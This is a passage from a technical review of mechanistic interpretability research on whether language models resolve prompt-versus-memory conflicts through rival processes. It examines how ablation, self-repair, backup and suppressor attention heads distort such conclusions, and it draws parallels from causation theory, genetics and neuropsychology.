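Campregher and colleagues also sorted the prompts by the type of answer they required. In GPT-2 small, the most influential heads varied in strength across answer types, but each stayed on the same side. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads changed sides. Head 24.5 promoted the prompt's answer when the answer was a place and the memorised answer when the answer was a language.

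Averages hide heads that change sides. Over the whole dataset, head 24.5 contributed a mean of only 0.03 logits to the margin, but its contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. Head 18.10, which also changed sides, had a mean of zero. The researchers measured these direct effects in the intact model, so self-repair can't have caused the reversals.

Li and colleagues varied how much support the prompt gives its false answer. In a simple conflict, the prompt contains one false sentence. In what they call a coherent conflict, several more sentences elaborate on it, for example by describing Beijing as the heart of France. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such passages made all 31 of their models more likely to follow the prompt.

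Li and colleagues set single heads in Gemma-2b to zero and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the context answer in simple conflicts. The table shows how removing each of the top four changed the probabilities of both answers.

| Head | Context answer, simple conflict | Context answer, coherent conflict | Memorised answer, simple conflict | Memorised answer, coherent conflict |
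|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

They call these four "context heads" because removing them helps the context answer. Under the usual labels, these would be memory heads in simple conflicts. Under either label, heads 9.3 and 13.5 have the opposite effect when a supporting passage accompanies the false statement. Because these are total effects, changes in later components may have contributed to the reversal.

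A similar experiment on whole attention and MLP layers is less convincing. Removing almost any of these layers made the memorised answer less probable when the prompt contained no false statement, and more probable after a coherent passage. Li and colleagues conclude that the layers' roles depend on the prompt, but general damage to the model could also explain the results. They used only capitals that the model knew, so without a false statement the memorised answer is already the most probable, and almost any damage can lower its probability. After a coherent passage its probability is about 0.03, and almost any damage can raise it. General damage explains the single-head results less well, because only two of the four heads reversed.

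Heads with a single purpose may be uncommon. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a census of where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B direct their attention as the model processes novels. The median head devoted less than a quarter of its attention to its most common operation, not counting attention to uninformative tokens. The census did not measure what the heads contribute to an answer.

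### Removals that cancel out

Removing a head may help on its own but not when other heads are removed too. Li and colleagues selected heads in Gemma-2b that, when removed individually, made the memorised answer more probable after a coherent passage. They then removed several at once on other prompts. The probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 without the top head, and 0.24 without the top three, but only 0.14 without the top ten.

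Self-repair could explain this if later components made up for some of the lost support for the context answer. A broader explanation is that a head's effect depends on its input. Removing early heads changes what later heads receive, so a later head that used to support the context answer may now support the memorised one, and removing it would weaken the memorised answer. Some heads may also have supported both answers all along, so that removing them weakens both.

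Heads that raise the logits of both answers could produce the rise and fall even if no other component responded. Suppose, for example, that each head adds 2 to the context answer's logit and 1 to the memorised answer's, and that all other words together count as much as one word with a logit of 4.

| Heads removed | Context logit | Memorised logit | Margin | Probability of memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
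| 0 | 10 | 6.5 | +3.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | +2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.16 |

Every removal moves the margin towards the memorised answer by the same amount. Its probability still falls eventually, because unrelated words become more likely than both answers. The four probabilities from Gemma-2b therefore don't show that its heads interact. Measuring the margin would have been more informative.

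Better evidence of interaction comes from a method that Li and colleagues designed to avoid the problem, called Just Run Twice. It has three steps:

1. Use a few examples to find heads that favour the desired answer when strengthened, and others that favour it when weakened. Discard any head that has the wrong effect in simple conflicts, in coherent ones, or on prompts with no conflict.
2. Run the model on the new prompt without changing anything, and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
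3. Run it again, adding a multiple of each saved output to what the head produces this time.

For each head in the last step,

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

where β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Suppose β is −1. If the head produces the same output in both runs, the two terms cancel and the head is simply removed. But if changes to earlier heads have made it start supporting the memorised answer, the formula subtracts what it originally did and keeps the new support. An ordinary ablation would delete the new support too.

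Li and colleagues prove that this can matter in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. The model has learned both to recall a fact about a subject and to copy the word that followed a trigger word earlier in the text. Its second head does both jobs. When the two conflict, the model copies if

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise recalls the fact. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the fact. If C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 2, the two sides are about 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies.

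The second head needs the first to find the word to copy, so if the first is removed, the second only recalls the fact. Ordinary ablation would remove both heads, since each supports copying in the intact model, and would delete the fact along with the copied word. Running the model twice removes the first head's output but subtracts only what the second head originally wrote, which was mostly copying, so the model outputs the fact. The proof shows that cancellation could arise this way, but not that it does in Gemma-2b.

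Comparing the two-run method with a single-run version in real models helps narrow down the explanations. The single-run version scales the same heads as it goes. If changing some heads didn't affect the outputs of the others, the two versions would be equivalent for the same scaling factors. But averaged over six kinds of fact in Gemma-2b, the share of correct answers after a coherent passage was 0.2% in the intact model, 52.7% with one run and 73.4% with two.

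This suggests that the chosen heads' outputs change when the researchers alter earlier heads. Heads that serve both answers can't explain that change on their own. The result doesn't distinguish self-repair from other kinds of dependence on input, because Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the later changes offset what the earlier heads had lost. The advantage of the second run also varies. In OLMo-7B, the second run raised the share of correct answers only from 63.4% to 66.5%, a difference that could come from how the researchers tuned the scaling factors.

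The method also works when an instruction conflicts with a habit. On the proverb prompts of Memo Trap, Gemma-2b gave the requested ending 26.5% of the time when intact and 74.6% of the time with two runs. A single run barely changed the rate, to 26.8%, while the pruning method of Jin and colleagues raised it to 57.8%. Changing a few heads can therefore weaken a memorised phrase as well as a memorised fact. But these heads were chosen on proverb prompts, so the result doesn't show that the same heads control answers about capitals.

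*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) provides clear evidence that later heads can depend on earlier ones in a task where memory plays no part. The models received worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, one of which used the wrong operation. Certain late heads then supported the wrong operation, and masking some early heads that were sensitive to the bad example reduced that support. The middle layers also encoded both operations, so finding two competing answers inside a model isn't enough to show that one of them comes from memory.

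Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, directly tested what happens when researchers leave out heads that contribute to both answers. They trained models on invented biographies, some of which contradicted each other on facts such as which university a person attended. Both answers came from memory, so this isn't an override, but it raises the same problem of assigning heads to answers.

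For each question, the researchers listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers, then set to zero the heads on the list for the answer the model gave. In OPT-2.7B, this switched the model to the other answer 47.6% of the time. When they spared the heads on both lists, they zeroed only about 14, but the success rate rose to 99.4%, presumably because the shared heads also supported the other answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same change raised the rate from 43% to 84%.

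Sparing the shared heads didn't help with conflicting facts about real people and events. The success rate barely changed in OPT-2.7B, from 51.6% to 51.1%, and fell in the other three models. Only 5 to 11 of the 30 heads were specific to one answer, fewer than for the invented people. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because real names also occur in many other places in the training data. They also looked for heads that took part in at least half of all conflicts, but replacing their outputs switched at most 29% of the answers about real facts. A universal set of heads for resolving conflicts therefore seems unlikely, although they describe their search as coarse.

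### Problems for the labels and problems for the processes

Most of these results cast doubt only on which heads belong to which process. A model could copy with one computation and recall with another, and use different heads for each depending on the topic or the wording. Weak specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B is also compatible with two processes, since each could be spread over many heads. Heads that serve both answers are a bigger problem, because the claim of rival processes requires that researchers can weaken one process without weakening the other, and shared heads make that hard.

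Memory recall may not be a single process either. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found that the answer comes from adding up several contributions:

- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country" and promote many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", without favouring the right one.
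- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also promote many answers of the requested kind.

Most of these contributions can't produce the right answer alone. The model outputs "Italy" because it is the word they all promote. Subject heads also promote facts that are irrelevant to the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

Chughtai and colleagues didn't study conflicts between memory and the prompt, but their result suggests that the same part of memory recall could support both sides. In the prompt that calls Rome the capital of France, relation heads that respond to "capital" would presumably promote both "Paris" and "Rome", since both are capitals. The margin between the two answers wouldn't show this, because equal support for both cancels out. This counts against treating recall as a single unit that opposes the prompt,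 but not against distinguishing recall from copying.

A more direct threat is evidence that one process can weaken the other before either has produced an answer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave vision-language models a false written statement that contradicted a fact they had memorised about a person, building or artwork. The prompt then either named the subject or showed a picture of it. For false statements about a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture.

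To find the cause, they stopped the tokens of the subject's name from attending to the false statement, which made the memorised answer much more probable. When they also restored the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the undisturbed run, most of the increase disappeared. Attention to the statement must therefore normally reduce what these MLP layers recall. Blocking attention from the picture to the statement had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the model identifies the subject of a picture too late for the statement to stop recall.

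These results still suggest two computations, since removing early MLP layers at the picture's position made the models less likely to give the memorised answer. But the computations aren't independent. For named subjects, the models favour the prompt's answer largely because reading the prompt weakens recall, not because two fully formed answers compete at the output.

The idea that the stronger signal wins is also open to question. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow an added instruction to either ignore the context or rely only on it. By comparing runs that differed only in this instruction, they found a single direction (a fixed vector) in the residual stream, at one layer, that controls whether the model gives the context answer or the memorised one. The dot product of the residual stream with this vector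 is a single number, and changing it switches the model between the two answers. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without this training, on prompts with no such instruction.

This looks more like a switch than a contest of strength, because the rejected answer need not have been the weaker one. The switch could still work by strengthening one answer's signal and weakening the other's, in which case much of the competition account would hold. It could also represent how much to rely on the prompt, as part of a single computation that never forms a second answer. Minder and colleagues assume that a model must extract one answer from memory and another from the context, then choose between them, but finding a direction that controls the choice doesn't test whether the model forms both answers first.

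## How redundancy distorts the verdict on which process won

Even if a model forms two answers separately, one by copying from the prompt and one by recall, removing heads could give the wrong verdict on which process won and which heads belong to it. An invented example makes this easy to check, because we build in the competition and so know the right verdict in advance.

### A competition with a known result

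The prompt again says that the capital of France is Rome. Four components affect the two answers, and the rest of the model favours neither.

- Head C copies "Rome" from the prompt and adds 3.0 to its logit.
- Suppressor S comes after C and subtracts 0.4 of whatever C wrote, which here is 1.2.
- Recall component R adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris".
- Backup B comes after S, so S can't suppress what B writes. B adds nothing while C works and adds 2.0 to "Rome" when C is gone.

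If we ignore the final normalisation, "Rome" has a logit of 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 and "Paris" has 1.0. The margin is +0.8, so the model answers "Rome", and context following wins because of C.

| What we remove | Rome | Paris | Margin | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 | |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| S | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| R | 1.8 | 0 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
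| C and B | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| C, with B and S frozen | −1.2 | 1.0 | −2.2 | −3.0 |

In the last row, B and S keep their outputs from the intact run, so S still subtracts 1.2 from a signal that is no longer there. The margin therefore falls by exactly C's direct effect.

When we remove C and let the others respond, the logit of "Rome" rises from 1.8 to 2.0, while C's direct effect falls from 3.0 to zero. By the usual formula,

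self-repair = 0.2 − (−3.0) = 3.2

Of this, 1.2 comes from S, which has nothing left to subtract, and 2.0 comes from B. Later components have restored more than C supplied.

The table also shows how much C and B depend on each other. Gong and colleagues define the interaction between two components as the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each one alone. Counting a fall in the margin as positive damage,

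interaction = 1.8 − (−0.2) − 0 = 2.0

The same number is how much B's importance grows when C is removed. Removing B causes no drop while C is there and a drop of 2.0 once C is gone. If two heads each added a fixed amount to "Rome", their interaction would be zero, however redundant they were.

### The main context head looks hostile to the context

Removing C raises the margin by 0.2. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that C does nothing for the prompt's answer, or slightly opposes it. If we counted every component whose removal raises the margin as part of memory, then C, S and R would all belong to memory. We would conclude that the model has no context heads, even though it answers from the context.

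Suppose recall is stronger, so that R adds 1.9 instead of 1.0. The intact margin is then −0.1, and the model answers "Paris". Removing C, the only head that was copying the prompt's answer, raises the margin to +0.1, and the model switches to that answer, "Rome".

Three numbers could describe C's contribution to "Rome". Its direct effect is 3.0. Its net contribution to the intact model is 1.8, because S cancels the other 1.2. Its total effect, measured by removing C alone, is −0.2. The net contribution of 1.8 seems to best explain why context won on this prompt, since S affected the intact run and B did not. Removing C and B together gives this figure. Freezing B and S gives 3.0, which overstates C's role.

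Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured a similar gap in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task, where the second prompt of each pair has three unrelated names. When they ran the original prompt but replaced the output of head 9.9, one of the three name movers, with its output on the second prompt, the margin fell by only 0.294. When they ran the second prompt and inserted head 9.9's output from the original, the margin rose by 2.575, more than for any other head.

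They call the difference of −2.281 an interaction effect, because it measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Like C, head 9.9 looks minor when we remove it from a working model, where other components can make up for its loss.

But the larger figure isn't simply the true one. If the original sentence is about Mary and John, "Mary" doesn't occur in the second prompt, so the suppressing heads have no earlier "Mary" to attend to. Inserting the output probably leaves out the suppression that normally counteracts head 9.9, which would make 2.575 more like C's 3.0 than C's 1.8.

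Insertion also misses some heads that removal finds. Nine heads in the published circuit help the model detect that a name has occurred twice. Ranking heads by removal puts all nine in the top 26 of the model's 144, but ranking them by insertion puts only one there. The output of these heads is useful only if other heads act on it, and no name occurs twice in the second prompt.

### A dormant backup looks like an idle part

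Removing B from the intact model changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant. Measuring the intact model more carefully might not correct this mistake. Gong and colleagues proved this with a simple construction that has a primary component, a backup and an idle component.

Let q be 1 while the primary component works and 0 once someone removes it. Let b be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone removes the backup. Written for a single logit, the model computes

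logit = base + w × [q + (1 − q) × b]

where w is the contribution that the answer needs. The idle component also has an activation of 1, but it doesn't appear in the equation.

While q is 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup or slightly changing its activation has no effect. The same is true of the idle component. The two also have the same activation, so any score computed only from activation, sensitivity and the effect of removal must be the same for both. Once q is 0, the expression in brackets equals b. The backup then supplies all of w, so removing it as well loses all of w, while removing the idle component still has no effect.

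The backup in this construction is always active. Only the later computation's use of its output changes, so a search for components that switch on after a removal would miss it too.

The proof covers only scores computed for one component at a time, in the intact model, on a fixed set of prompts. The backup might be active on other prompts. The weights might also reveal a connection, and there is some evidence that they do in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues compared the output of two name movers with the weights that determine where ten later heads attend. Heads with a closer match tended to respond more strongly when the researchers varied the name movers' signal, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Ten heads are too few to establish a dependable method, but this comparison could suggest which heads to test.

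Real backups may not be completely dormant either. Gong and colleagues tested several scores computed from the intact model on the eight documented backup heads. The best score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the backups leave a faint trace in the intact model. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers raised the figure to 94%.

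The word "backup" can also mislead in the other direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effect of each documented backup changes when the name movers are removed. Removing head 10.2 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers, which is how a backup should behave. The effect of removing head 11.2 reversed, raising the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowering it by 0.24 without the name movers.

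The effect hardly changed for three other heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), with interactions of at most 0.02. These heads seem to supply the right name alongside the name movers, so they are redundant but do not respond to a loss. Head 9.0 could not have responded, because it runs in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third.

### A failed flip says little about strength

The model in the example answers "Rome" by a margin of only 0.8, and only C and B can supply that answer. It still answers "Rome" when we remove either one alone, which could be misread as evidence that context following won comfortably or that many heads support it. The unchanged answer after removing C shows that something could replace C, but not how far ahead the prompt's answer was. If B could supply 10.0 instead of 2.0, removing C would raise the margin to 9.0, but the margin in the intact model would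 still be 0.8.

Removing components one at a time can miss a group that the model needs. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those in training. Some components had large gradients, meaning that small changes to their weights would have changed the model's error a lot, but removing them individually had little effect. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, removing them individually raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero.

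Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single removals predict. That figure seems too high because it divides the joint loss by the average loss from removing one head. Each model had three or four such heads, so their separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that. Some of the remaining excess may come from counting only perfectly sorted lists as correct, since the correct number's lead over the alternatives can shrink a lot before the model starts getting lists wrong.

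Unlike the dormant backup in the proof, these components had large gradients in the intact model. So a score computed on the intact model can sometimes identify components that one-at-a-time removal misses.

Removing more of a model can also do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all 26 heads of the name circuit from GPT-2 small, and the margin fell by about 4.8. When they removed all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.7. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was in place, and removing them lowered the margin by 1.44. Without the circuit, those heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raised the margin by 1.08. How far an answer moves therefore depends on what remains in the model as well as what the researchers removed, so a small movement is poor evidence that the removed part was weak.

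### Suppressors that pass for memory recall

In the example, removing S helps the prompt's answer most, raising the margin by 1.2. Removing R raises it by only 1.0. S therefore looks like the strongest part of memory recall, although it adds nothing to "Paris" and would behave the same way if the model had learned nothing about France.

This matters for the best-known experiments on competition in GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues credit heads 10.7 and 11.10 with supporting the "factual mechanism" because they oppose the prompt's answer, but both are known copy suppressors. McDougall and colleagues found evidence that head 10.7 suppresses copying even when there is no fact to recall. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it opposed the repetition more than any other head in the model.

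Ortu and colleagues write that the factual answer gains mostly because the heads penalise the false one. The problem is counting this penalty as part of the factual side. Dotsinski and colleagues avoid this by restating the finding as heads promoting or suppressing copying while leaving recall largely unchanged.

How we label S affects what we conclude about the two processes. If we count S as part of memory, the total opposition to "Rome" in the example is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2. If C then copies more strongly and writes 5.0 instead of 3.0, S subtracts 2.0 and the opposition rises to 3.0, so memory seems to have become stronger when only copying has. If we instead remove C, the opposition falls from 2.2 to 1.0, so weakening context following seems to have cut memory by more than half. We might then conclude that the two processes aren't separate, although in this example they are, and R contributes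 1.0 throughout.

Measurements from the name task suggest that the opposition from the real heads depends on the strength of the copied signal. Head 8.6 helps steer the name movers towards the right name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed it, the harm done by head 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62, and that done by head 11.10 fell from 0.83 to 0.41. When they removed the name movers themselves, head 10.7 stopped opposing the right name and supported it by 0.27. The name task has no conflict between memory and the prompt, so these numbers may not apply to the "Redefine" prompts. However, the name movers are also among the main heads that copy the false answer in those prompts.

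Strengthening a suppressor is also a poor test of recall. If we multiply S's output by five, it subtracts 6.0, and the logit of "Rome" falls to −3.0. "Paris" then beats "Rome" even if R contributes nothing. The experiment in which Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention by five has the same weakness.

Copy suppression can therefore exaggerate the role of memory relative to copying in two ways. Removing a copying head makes that head look weaker than it is, and removing the suppressors makes memory look stronger than it is.

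Removing only head 10.7 would make the suppression look weaker than it is, because head 11.10, in the next layer, partly makes up for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues found that head 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When they held head 10.7 fixed, head 11.10 responded to the name movers nearly four times as strongly.

### The reply from partial repair

Rushing and Nanda give a reasonable reply to some of these worries. To find the parts of a model that perform a task, researchers only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, not measure each contribution exactly. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects leaves them near the top. If later components restored 70% of C's contribution of 3.0, removing C would still have a measured effect of 0.9, easy to spot among hundreds of heads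 with effects of 0.01 each. On ordinary text, models only partly compensate for the removal of a single head on average, so most of the important heads should remain detectable.

The results from GPT-2 small partly support this. Head 9.9 ranks 1st of 144 heads by insertion and 12th by removal, so a search based on removal would probably still find it. The four documented backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by insertion, but only between 15th and 128th by removal.

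Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These figures are weaker evidence against the reply than they seem, because they give hundreds of unimportant heads the same weight as the few important ones. They also depend on the replacement prompt. When the replacement prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92.

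Rushing and Nanda note that the reply may fail on narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete or excessive. It may also fail if repair differs between components, because those of middling importance may then end up in the wrong group. Both cautions apply to overrides, which researchers mostly study on narrow sets of prompts such as false statements about capitals. The reply also does not help with a dormant backup, which has no effect in the intact model.

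Self-repair also makes it harder to tell which process won. Finding a circuit means separating large effects from tiny ones, but explaining an override means comparing components on opposite sides, whose effects may be similar in size. C contributes three times as much as R. If later components restored two thirds of C's contribution and none of R's, removing either one would move the margin by 1.0. If they restored any more of C's, R would look stronger. The 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers of their model would be enough.

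If later components restored the same share of both contributions, C would still come out ahead. So the reply works for overrides only if repair is about equal for the two answers. Copy suppression gives some reason to doubt this, although little may be repaired when induction heads, which also copy from the prompt, are removed. None of the head-removal studies of overrides measured repair separately for the two answers, so we can't say which answer their comparisons favour.

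## Whether backups count against distinct processes

Backups make rival processes harder to find, but they don't necessarily show that a model lacks distinct processes. A model might still answer "Rome" after losing the heads that copied it, even if it had a distinct copying process. Philosophers, geneticists and neuropsychologists have all had to decide how much to infer when removing something changes nothing, and their experience mostly counts against inferring that there was never a distinct process.

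### Causes that make no difference

Ablation studies assume that one event caused another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this test of causation to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, and argues that interpretability researchers often ignore its known failures.

In the standard counterexample, one assassin shoots and kills the victim while a second stands by and would have shot if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, so by the simple test the first assassin's shot didn't cause the death, which is plainly wrong. Philosophers call this preemption. In overdetermination, both assassins shoot at the same moment and either shot would have been enough. Removing either shot alone would not have prevented the death, so by the same test neither shot caused it.

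Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. This seems right, although the backups in the name task contribute a little even in the intact model. Mueller also writes that simple ablation would reveal the first component and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup restores only part of the loss. If it restores all of it, a researcher would miss both.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same token, their contributions usually add up, so removing one measurably lowers the token's logit. But the answer can be overdetermined even if its logit isn't, as when either of two heads alone can keep "Rome" ahead of "Paris".

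McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output, the layer that produces it in the intact model or the circuits that would compensate for that layer's loss. They suggest that the theory of actual causation might help. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed this theory to handle cases like the assassins. In Halpern's later version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

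1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would have been different if X had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, the second assassin didn't shoot. If we hold that fixed and remove the first shot, the victim lives, so the first shot is a cause. When both assassins shoot, the victim lives only if we remove both shots, so the two shots together are the cause, and each is part of it.

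In a language model, the second condition describes removing a head while freezing its backup. In the invented France example, removing head C with only its backup frozen changes the answer to "Paris", so C caused "Rome" even though removing C alone had no such effect. By this condition, the answer to McGrath and colleagues' question is the layer that acts in the intact model.

The definition is less helpful for deciding whether there are two processes, because it starts from variables that somebody has already chosen and provides no way to tell which grouping of heads is correct. The cause of "Rome" may be one head if every head is a separate variable, but it is copying if all the copying heads form one variable.

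### What biologists learned from removing parts

Biologists often find that different structures do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) called this degeneracy and distinguished it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on degeneracy in neuroscience, gives the genetic code as the classic example, since several DNA "words" specify the same amino acid. It also describes two computer models of a small circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm. The models have completely different ion channels and synapses but the same firing pattern. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm despite structural differences.

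By this definition, the backup heads in the name task are at least partly degenerate, because only four of the eight act much like the name movers. A function can therefore be real without belonging to one particular structure. But the pyloric models also show that identical behaviour isn't enough to identify the structure that produced it.

Genetics provides a closer parallel to self-repair. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of disrupting egfl7, a zebrafish gene that helps to form blood vessels. A mutation cut the gene's protein short, while a knockdown left the gene intact but used a synthetic molecule to reduce the protein by about 80%. The knockdown caused severe blood vessel defects. The mutants grew into fertile adults, and fewer than 5% of them had brain haemorrhages, although the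 mutation should have been at least as harmful as the knockdown.

The knockdown molecule might have been toxic, so Rossi and colleagues injected it into a mixed group of embryos, a quarter of which should have been full mutants. A generally toxic molecule should have harmed the mutants as often as the others. Of 32 embryos with defects, only 3 were full mutants, compared with the 8 expected by chance. The researchers then found that related genes, the emilins, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos. Adding emilin RNA to knockdown embryos rescued a significant proportion of them.

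*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) identified a trigger for this response. Cells copy a gene into messenger RNA before making its protein, and they often destroy faulty copies. In several zebrafish and mouse genes, the destruction of these copies, not the loss of the protein, made related genes more active. Supplying normal RNA didn't stop the response, but blocking the destruction of the faulty copies reduced or stopped it. Fish with the whole egfl7 gene deleted had no RNA from it to destroy. Their emilins responded more weakly, and they had pronounced blood vessel defects. So a knockout, like a knockdown, can fail to trigger full compensation.

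This matters for ablation because the response depended on how the researchers disabled the gene, not just on which function was lost. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small, where most backup heads respond mainly to something other than the answer that the name movers write. Two ablations that remove the same answer could therefore cause different amounts of repair. The parallel is partial because cells respond by changing how active their genes are, while a language model's weights stay fixed.

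A removal that does little also does not always mean that something compensated for it. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* reports that zebrafish with a mutation in the gene chsy1 were healthy, although earlier knockdowns had caused severe defects. The related genes that the researchers measured were no more active than usual. The knockdowns may have caused damage unrelated to chsy1, much as a badly chosen replacement value can exaggerate the importance of an attention head.

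The geneticists concluded that other genes can take over enough of egfl7's function to keep the fish healthy, not that egfl7 has no function of its own.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists can't choose which part of a brain to remove, so they compare patients with different injuries. If one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, task 2 may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking. If a second patient can do task 2 but not task 1, difficulty alone can't explain both results. Researchers call this pair of results a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate modules.

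*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known example from reading. One patient read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that readers have one route for known words and another for spelling rules.

The attempts to separate memory heads from context heads have the same logic, except that the researchers choose the damage.

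In 1995, David Plaut showed that a network without separate modules for concrete and abstract words could still produce a double dissociation between them. His network learned to read 40 words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. It represented each word's meaning with 98 semantic units, and concrete words activated more of these than abstract words did. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the semantic units and helped them settle on the right meaning.

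Plaut then damaged the network in two places. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. Two real patients showed the same patterns. One read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract words, and the other read 36% of concrete words but 55% of abstract words. The network had no separate part for either kind of word. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because they had more features, and abstract words relied more on the direct connections from the letters.

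Bullinaria objects that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", because the two places do contribute differently to the two kinds of words. The objection is fair, but "abstract" and "concrete" were still the wrong names for the difference that the damage revealed. The same could be true of overrides. Removing two sets of heads might affect memorised answers and context answers differently because the sets do different work, even if neither set is a process for recalling facts or for following the prompt.

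Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, with no hidden layer and only two sets of connections. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections in one set. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. Damaging the connections among the semantic units nearly always hurt performance on concrete words more.

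So random damage to a single set of connections can produce both patterns. But Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of words, however small, and among 100 damaged networks a few will nearly always show the less common pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point about another single-mechanism network, in which the apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. A few striking heads or prompts are therefore weak evidence for separate processes, and averages over many heads or prompts are better evidence.

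A double dissociation can also come from different amounts of damage to one shared resource. Suppose performance on task 1 drops quickly under light damage and then levels off, while performance on task 2 holds up for longer and then collapses. A lightly damaged patient will do worse on task 1 than on task 2, and a heavily damaged patient will do the reverse. But the heavily damaged patient will usually do worse than the lightly damaged one on both tasks. The results from Lietzow and colleagues don't fit this pattern. They removed two sets of heads from the Qwen and LLaVA models, and removing each set harmed one kind of answer more than removing the other set did.

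Bullinaria argues that in small networks a single unit can act as a module, and that the resulting double dissociations disappear as networks grow and processing is spread over more units. Damage to larger networks usually harms irregular items before regular ones, which is only a single dissociation. But he accepts that a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation if the items differ in two ways at once, for example if the irregular words are common and the regular ones rare. Prompts for overrides can also differ in several ways, such as how common the fact is and how long the false passage is, so this exception may well apply to them.

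### Three possible conclusions

Redundancy alone doesn't refute rival processes. Even if no copying head is necessary for "Rome", copying may still have produced it, just as an assassin can cause a death that a backup assassin would otherwise have caused. If a process had to contain a necessary head, GPT-2 small would have no process for moving names, but removing the name movers and their backups together does far more damage than removing them one by one.

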